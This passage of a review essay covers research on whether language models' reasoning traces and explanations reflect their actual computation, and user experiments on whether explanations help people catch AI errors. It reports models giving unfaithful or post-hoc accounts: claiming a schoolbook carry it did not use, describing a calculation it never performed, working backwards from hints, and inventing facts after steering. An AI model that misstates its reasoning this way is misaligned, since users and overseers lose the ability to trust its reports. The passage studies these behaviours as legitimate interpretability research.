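Written steps let a model carry an intermediate result into its next round of calculation, as in the coat example. They are optional if the model can solve the problem in a single round, but necessary if the problem takes more than one. For tasks that need written steps, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommends thinking of the trace as a scratchpad instead of as the model's account of its own reasoning.

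Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Writing out the steps changed the answer less often for easier sums at any given model size, and less often in larger models for any given type of sum. On seven of their eight question collections, reasoning also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and a problem that requires written steps in one model may not require them in a more capable one.

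Conflicting evidence can also make a model's answer more sensitive to the removal of a reasoning step. Basu and Chakraborty gave models invented reviews that either expressed one clear opinion or mixed praise with criticism, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". For Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer 3% of the time for clear reviews and 35% of the time for mixed ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 8% and 28%.

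Many consumer questions are easy in this sense. A model can state how long a shopper has to return a kettle without writing out any steps, so its answer need not depend on the reasons it gives. Comparing several phone contracts with different discounts and fees is more likely to require written steps, and the customer can check the arithmetic in them.

Reliance on the steps depends on the model as well as the difficulty of the task. The model o4-mini relied on its steps even when deciding whether a film review was positive, which most of the other models could do without them. A model can also rely on steps that are badly reasoned. In FaithCoT-Bench, the experts labelled 38% of traces on hard logic problems unfaithful, and 18% on easy ones, often because the model had skipped steps or contradicted itself.

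## Measurements inside the model

People who label a trace can judge only its text, and researchers who edit one usually see only whether the answer changes. Anyone with a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes between reading a question and producing the next token. A language model calculates in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers per token, called activations, into another. A model with 4 billion parameters may have 2,560 activations per token at every layer, with no labels to show what each one represents.

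### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small formula that predicts something from a model's activations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has only two activations, a and b, and a researcher wants to predict whether it will tell a shopper "30 days". The researcher records a and b on many questions, notes the model's eventual answers, and looks for the weights that predict them best. The result might be:

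Score = 2a − b

Probability of "30 days" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

If a is 1.5 and b is 1 on a new question, the score is 2 and the probe gives "30 days" a probability of 88%. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information.

Activation patching tests for use by changing the activations. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, by Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss, provides a simple case. A model reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and has to say what the capital of Uganda is, with a citation if the document helped. In a second run, the document is about something else. The researchers copy some activations from one run into the other and measure the lead of the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop:

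Score = (patched lead − lead with the irrelevant document) ÷ (lead with the relevant document − lead with the irrelevant document)

If the lead is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The copied activations restored half the difference, so they affect whether the model cites.

### Answers that a probe can read before the trace gives them

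Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model's answer becomes predictable. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

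- A probe read the activations up to that point. Probes that read one token at a time did hardly better than chance, so the researchers used a type that learns which tokens to weight most.
- They cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if any.

On MMLU, the first two methods were often right from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the differences in how quickly the methods' accuracy rose through the trace. A value near zero means the answer became predictable from the activations at about the same rate as it appeared in the text.

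| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU traces "performative". When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of more than 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, so a reader would have seen careful deliberation that did not change the answer.

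A high reading does not always mean the answer is final. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2, so stopping the model at that point would have given the wrong answer. The difference between the versions appeared in the trace at step 38, and the trace and the probe both switched to the right answer.

Such losses were small on average. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, but saved only half the tokens.

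Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are a weak sign of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's reading started above 90% and stayed there. About 2% of the steps in those traces were changes of direction, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but this overstates a rate that only roughly doubles. They also found that neither the shift in the probe's reading nor the change of direction in the text consistently came first.

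Answers from smaller models in the DeepSeek family were harder to predict at the start of the trace. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, prediction accuracy on the same MMLU questions began near chance and took more than half of the trace to catch up. This fits the earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that one model can need written steps to solve a problem that a more capable model can solve without them.

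Du and colleagues found a related pattern without looking inside the model, by restarting traces from each step. With its reasoning mode on, a small Qwen model was likely to reach the right answer from every point in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. Only 12% of its wrong answers were likely from the first step onwards, and most became likely only later in the trace. A trace may therefore be more informative about how a model went wrong than about how it got an easy question right.

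### What an answer probe is reading

Calling a trace "performative" implies that the model has chosen its answer, but a probe could be detecting something other than that choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a trace often names several candidate answers before giving a final one. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not that candidate becomes the final answer.

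They tested this on invented puzzles by training two probes at the same position, just before the trace named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the upcoming name 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. The other identified the final answer only 22% of the time, hardly better than the chance rate of 19%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens beforehand, but was right 86% of the time one token beforehand.

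This result does not overturn *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also tested another Qwen model on MMLU, with its reasoning mode on and a probe that used the whole trace so far. In that setting, which is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they could not say which change reversed the result. *Reasoning Theater* also has evidence from cutting traces short, which does not depend on a probe.

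Changing the activations gives better evidence of an early decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning trace began, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the model change its answer. The model then wrote reasons for the new answer. Some of these traces contained invented facts that supported it, some contained a conclusion that did not follow, and many contained both.

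The results differ for maths problems. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that almost all traces began with no identifiable guess, and that steps seemed to affect the answer only up to a certain point.

### How one model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its calculation. The researchers broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that are active on recognisable kinds of text, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others. They then asked the model to add 36 and 59.

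The model used two sets of features in parallel to add 36 and 59. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total of roughly 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a total ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit feature affected the model's output. It was active in an unrelated task, predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic of last digits requires.

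The example shows that a model can correctly explain a standard method that its measured calculation does not follow, but one example cannot establish how often this happens. The explanation was also post-hoc, requested after the model had answered, so it provides little evidence about steps written before an answer. Anthropic states that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. The model could have used a carry in the part that the method missed.

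Using the same method, the researchers also found a case where Claude's written explanation did match its computation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

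Other studies of addition used different models, so they are not direct replications. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by rotation, which is also unlike the schoolbook method. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, looked directly for a carry by swapping activations between sums that had one and sums that did not. The carry seemed to appear in the middle layers, but this signal was probably the tens digit of the answer, which changed whenever the carry did in those pairs. The effect vanished with random pairs, which separated the two.

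In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carry in addition problems from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's activations, but changing those activations did not reliably change the carry. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of sums chosen so that a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Direct patching never produced the predicted answer, and a method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced it in 12.5% of cases. The model may spread the carry over many activations, it may not use the information the probe reads, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, and the experiment does not establish which.

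Dalton's results were different when the model wrote out its working. Blocking its access to a pair of steps, one that produced a carry and one that used it, disrupted the answer more than blocking two random steps. Blocking only the step that used the carry made little difference, probably because the model could recover the number from the step before. Blocking the pair also disrupted other digits, so the carry may not explain the whole effect. Still, a model that uses a different method when it answers immediately may depend on the schoolbook steps when it writes them first. The the explanation "I carried the 1" could therefore be unfaithful when the model gives it after answering, but largely faithful when it is part of the working.

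### What makes a model add a citation

A citation is another kind of explanation that researchers can trace inside a model. Van Dort and Heuss applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using single-fact questions like the one about Uganda. They found no single component that decides whether to cite. Many components contribute, in roughly three stages:

1. In the first layer, the model enriches its representation of "Uganda" in the document. The activations at "Uganda" in the question then mark whether the two names match. The question is identical in both runs, but patching this one position could restore or remove the citation.
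2. Components in layers 10 to 20 pass the signal on. Disabling one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one alone typically recovered only 10% to 30%.
3. Later layers combine these signals and raise the score of the opening bracket.

The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences on the citation, as they should have been if the citation reflected where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies on shallow matching of names to choose citations, in a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain why planting a few words in the wrong passage can move a citation there.

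The conclusion goes slightly further than the experiment supports. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a reliable sign that the document contained the answer. A better test would use a document that names Uganda but does not give its capital. The researchers also did not map how the model produces the answer, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap.

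The interventions confirm that these components affect citation. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions that required several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain that still left almost all answers without the right set.

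This control over citations can help or harm users. Across the full set of simple questions, strengthening the components added correct citations but also a few unwarranted ones. A developer could use the same adjustment to make a product cite more often without making its answers rely more on the documents, and a user who saw the extra links would have no way to know this.

### Parallel computation and serial text

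*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, builds a general argument on findings like these. A model's components work in parallel, so to solve 24 ÷ 3 it may recall the result, place 24 in the eight times table and compute the division, all in the same round of calculation. A written explanation has to present steps one after another, so it usually describes at most one of these routes. Models also learn to write concise, convincing text, which does not particularly encourage them to describe the route that most influenced the answer.

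A model may also have more than one route to the same answer, which adds to the difficulty. If a researcher blocks one route, another may take over. Barez and colleagues offer this as a reason why deleting a step so often leaves the answer unchanged. It also weakens deletion tests, because the model may have been using the step until the researcher deleted it.

They write that an explanation can give enough insight without describing every number, but it should follow sound reasoning, affect the conclusion, and disclose the relevant causes. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers.

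The argument shows that nobody can assume a trace is faithful, but it does not show that traces are generally unfaithful. This is because the parallel work happens within each round of calculation, and whatever passes between the thousands of rounds in a long trace has to go through the text.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, build their account of the trace on this point. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory is wiped, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever helped them continue, which need not be what an onlooker would need to understand their method. In symbols, if Sₖ is the text after k rounds and M is the model:

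Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

Software often stores earlier activations to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. On this view, the trace is a working state that makes the next step possible, not a report of the steps already taken.

Their example is a program that calculates each number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from the ones before it. The program needs the first five numbers to reach 42, but they don't explain how it got there because they don't include the rule. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would work just as well, but the numbers it wrote would not mean what they appear to mean.

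So a trace can be necessary to an answer and still explain it poorly, which reconciles many of the conflicting test results. The idea that traces contain a private code is more speculative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rewording traces did little harm, and Dalton found that traces from the final version of Olmo also improved the answers of two earlier versions. Those versions are closely related and might share a code, but the simpler explanation is that the words have roughly their ordinary meaning.

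### Explanations that are useful but incomplete

Some researchers reply that a trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Barez and colleagues summarise the argument with the example of a model that might reach a diagnosis by copying similar examples from its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the textbook reasoning against the patient, however the model reached its diagnosis. Zaman and Srivastava's objection to hint tests, that leaving something out is different from making something up, also supports this view.

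The reply is convincing when the stated reasons are enough to establish the answer. A customer who checks each line of a phone contract calculation will know that £435 is right, even if the model got there by approximating the total and working out its last digit. The reply is much weaker when the answer rests on a judgment. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives her savings as the reason, everything it writes about her savings may be true, and she will still contest the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about biases that are visible only in the model's actual computation.

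Measurements inside the model could in principle expose the postcode, but they are far from routine. Probes and patching require access to the model's activations, so most researchers use small open-weight models. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Reasoning Theater* studies larger models, but it shows when an answer became predictable, not why the model chose it. Anthropic can examine its own closed models, but in 2025 its researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a single reasoning trace can run to thousands of words.

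## Experiments on whether explanations help users catch errors

Someone who asks a chatbot about a savings account sees an answer, perhaps with reasons or links, and has to decide whether to act on it without being able to record the chatbot's activations or edit its reasoning trace. Researchers study that decision by showing people questions with an AI system's answers, some of which the researchers know are wrong, and varying what accompanies each answer. If people who see reasons accept more of the wrong answers than people who see none, the reasons are probably responsible.

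These experiments test whether an explanation, faithful or not, is useful. Sun (2026) calls this usefulness "utility" in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

The easiest way to compare explanations is to ask people how much they trust the system or how good they find its reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people rate how well an AI system justified its answers, from 1 to 7. Among answers with an explanation, correct ones averaged 5.52 and incorrect ones 5.51. A developer could not tell from these ratings alone whether the explanations helped anyone spot a mistake.

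Counting how many answers people accept is better, but the total doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong, and that two kinds of explanation each raise the number of answers people accept from 60 to 70.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
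| Explanation A | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Explanation B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Users decide correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. An explanation can help them tell the two apart, or it can just make the system more convincing, which increases acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. Experiments on appropriate reliance therefore need to measure users' decisions on right and wrong answers separately.

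### Earlier findings on acceptance and the cost of checking

The best-known experiments from before chatbots became common found something close to explanation B. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were on three sets of questions. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

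Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, whereas some researchers had blamed fixed biases in human thinking. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, and in some conditions explanations reduced it. If so, a traveller may well glance at a terminal map beside an answer but skip a ten-page airport directory that contains the same information.

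### Five ways of presenting an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested reasoning traces from a language model, which neither of those experiments used. The researchers gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about such a problem but usually not enough to solve it or check the answer themselves.

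Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the others at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
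- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, written by another model
- the answer with a one-sided, post-hoc explanation arguing that it was correct
- the answer with post-hoc arguments both for and against it

Their main measure is false trust:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

If someone judges six answers correct and two of those are wrong, their false trust is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. In the results table, the "Gap" column is the acceptance of right answers minus the acceptance of wrong ones, so a bigger gap means people were better at telling them apart.

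| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

(Other figures in the paper imply slightly different rates for wrong answers, such as 53% for the answer alone and 55% for the trace.)

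In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones, which is the pattern of explanation A. The paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but these figures do not support that conclusion for traces. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large for people who saw a trace as for those who saw arguments on both sides, although the paper describes the two-sided format as the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

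The phrase fits the one-sided explanation better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to 58%. Even with that explanation, acceptance of right answers rose much more.

Palod and colleagues also state in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. However, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging the answer without an explanation. That is plausible, and it implies that the explanations gave them some basis for judging it.

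False trust can also be a misleading measure of harm. The one-sided explanation lowered it from 47.3% to 43.9% even though people accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted many more right ones. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be 9% for the answer alone and 7% for the trace, even though people were no better at spotting errors.

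The sample is small for any of these conclusions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% with two-sided arguments amounts to about seven answers. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points either way, and probably more because judgments by the same person are not independent. The two-sided format is promising, but the experiment is too small to show that it works. The traces' effect on right answers is slightly larger than its margin of error, but it is one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

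Familiarity with the problem may also have mattered. People who said they knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly with no explanation and 62% with two-sided arguments. People who could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly with no explanation, about the same as guessing, and 57% to 59% with a trace, a summary or two-sided arguments. These subgroups are even smaller, so the results at most weakly suggest that explanations help people who cannot solve a problem themselves and can distract those who already know the answer.

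Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the actual traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, though DeepSeek-R1 may also have written more confusing traces for the problems it got wrong.

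### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with questions more like the ones people ask chatbots, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

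| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per question when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. The false answer to such a question often sounds more natural than the true one, so the high rates of overreliance do not apply to ordinary questions.

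Which format is best depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, and people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, the share of questions they end up answering correctly is:

Sources only: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)

Explanation and sources: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

When the AI is right about 57% of the time, people reach the same number of correct final answers with sources alone as with sources and an explanation. When the AI is more accurate than that, adding an explanation produces more correct final answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people who received 1,000 answers with both would reject nearly 60 fewer right answers than people who had only sources, but would accept about 9 more wrong ones. That tradeoff is good for trivia but possibly bad for questions about drug doses.

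The sources had an effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Participants clicked on at least one in 26% of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Part of that difference may reflect who chose to click. Kim and colleagues had also checked that the linked pages were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate. Many of the links in the audits of deployed products would not have passed that check.

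Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. If the effect is real, a developer who makes explanations more consistent without making the answers more accurate would remove a clue that users rely on.

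In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine believed its explanations at least partly reflected how it had reached its answers, some because it wrote in steps and others because it cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. The hint tests, in which traces often omitted the cue that had changed the answer, support their caution.

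### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

Besides accepting a wrong answer, a reader can miss a flaw in the reasoning, which matters most when nobody can look up the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such flaws in reasoning about moral judgments. They showed each of 800 people one image, a description of a situation, and an AI system's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted one of three flaws in the rest, then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

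| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a key step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Containing a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People caught most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of omissions. A reader can notice an omission only by thinking of what should have been there. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw. The models were also worse at detecting omissions than other flaws. A trace that leaves out a user's guess or a bank's reliance on a postcode has this kind of flaw.

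The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" and "possibly" to some explanations and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others. People reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their average trust ratings were 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70, respectively. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors than neutral wording did, but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

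These averages appear to include the intact explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Some of the fall may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for omissions. Asking participants about errors also prompted them to look for one. Chatbots don't do this, so people may catch fewer flaws in everyday use.

Participants who noticed a planted flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning. People do lower their trust when they notice a flaw, so the difficulty is getting them to notice it.

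### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

An AI system may help users notice problems by explaining why it is uncertain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage, and two documents that people could open on the same page. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the system's certainty or uncertainty, and the third got no explanation. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

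| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Explaining the uncertainty may have made people slightly more cautious about both correct and incorrect verdicts, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The explanations were also hard to follow. For example, when checking the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, the system cited a headline denying the claim as a reason to be more certain that the claim was false. It then cited part of the same headline as a reason to be less certain.

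Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, almost everyone looked at the evidence, which was one click away on the same page. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations reduced this checking. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups with explanations did not use significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to the passages that mattered.

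Warren and colleagues conclude that accessible evidence helps people judge an AI system's output. This is reasonable given how participants behaved and what they wrote afterwards, but the experiment did not measure the effect of evidence because every group had it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability, so they could trust a misleading document because it contained statistics.

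### Designs meant to prompt checking

Several teams have built interfaces that try to make people check AI advice more or make checking easier. The simplest adds a disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people attempted logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a warning to verify it, with the words the model was least sure of highlighted, or as guidance that left them to work out the final answer.

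These measures reduced overreliance, but generally by making people follow less advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This is a little more encouraging than what developers told the Competition and Markets Authority about disclaimers, but the participants had just answered the question themselves, so they were better prepared to doubt the advice than someone who goes straight to a chatbot. Withholding the answer made people rely more on their own judgment and take significantly longer. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

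A more elaborate approach links each claim in an answer to the evidence for it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that breaks an AI answer into separate claims, matches them to claims in research papers, and marks those with no support. It also shows what the answer left out, which addresses the kind of flaw that Park and colleagues' participants missed most often. At NASA, 26 researchers used it and a standard interface with source links to edit AI-written drafts about Mars missions. The team measured how much of each draft survived:

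Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

A reliance score of 1 means that the researcher changed nothing. Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface, but reliance barely differed, at 0.73 with the standard interface and 0.75 with the new one. Researchers left about three-quarters of the text unchanged with either interface. They also found the new interface less usable, and more than half mentioned the time limit of roughly 20 minutes per task. The score counts edits whether or not they correct anything, so the study does not show how many errors people caught.

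Another approach lets people edit the reasoning before the model answers. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned DeepSeek-R1's trace into a branching diagram in which users could change or delete steps and answer questions about their circumstances. The 16 participants asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in their ageing parents' finances. They felt more in control than with an editable block of text and more confident in their decisions (6.06 out of 7, up from 5.06), but not significantly more cautious about the model's response. Such dilemmas have no right answer, so nobody could tell whether the added confidence was justified. More confidence without more caution would be worrying if users were asking factual questions.

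Interactive displays can help when people have something definite to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others saw the same solutions as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram, with buttons to move through the steps. The text group detected 73.5% of errors in about 65 seconds per problem, while the interactive groups detected 80.6% to 85.6% in 58 to 60 seconds. About nine in ten solutions in the collection contained a planted mistake, so the study provides much less evidence on how often people would wrongly reject a correct solution.

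The table compares the designs, including the links that Kim and colleagues tested.

| Design | Effect on errors | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides (Palod and colleagues) | 47% of wrong answers accepted instead of 54%, within the margin of error | No figure, but two arguments to read |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 68% of wrong answers accepted instead of 78% | 30 seconds more when the AI was wrong, 11 when it was right |
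| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Less overreliance; better overall judgment on logic questions only | A short warning to read |
| Answer withheld (Bo and colleagues) | Less overreliance, with no general gain in appropriate reliance | Significantly more time |
| Claims linked to evidence (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Not measured; people edited about as much as before | No figure, but lower usability |
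| Editable reasoning (Pang and colleagues) | Not measured | No figure |
| Step-by-step display (Zhou and colleagues) | 81–86% of errors detected instead of 74% | 5 to 7 seconds less |

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people can verify the answer from what is on the screen. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every step was school arithmetic that participants could redo, so a clearer layout helped them find more errors. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could rarely solve. People who can't check an answer have to judge the explanation by how it sounds, which is when a fluent but wrong argument misleads them most. Most readers are in the same position when they are told why a particular pension suits them, unless the explanation links to a page that lets them verify it.

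Expertise helps only if people have time to use it. NASA's researchers could check a paper, but with 20 minutes and four unfamiliar papers, many of them accepted the draft as it was. That fits Vasconcelos's view that people check when checking is easy enough or the stakes are high enough. This view would also explain why people opened documents embedded in the page far more often than links to other websites, although Warren and colleagues also suggest that a fact-checking task may have felt more serious than trivia.

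People also had different options in these experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, they had to answer yes or no, so rejecting the AI's answer meant committing to the opposite one. In Warren and colleagues' study, they could choose to do more research, which took no effort because they never had to do it. This may be one reason why people accepted 78% of unexplained wrong answers in the first study but used only 36% of such answers in the second. Kim and colleagues had also picked questions that mislead people, which contributed to the difference.

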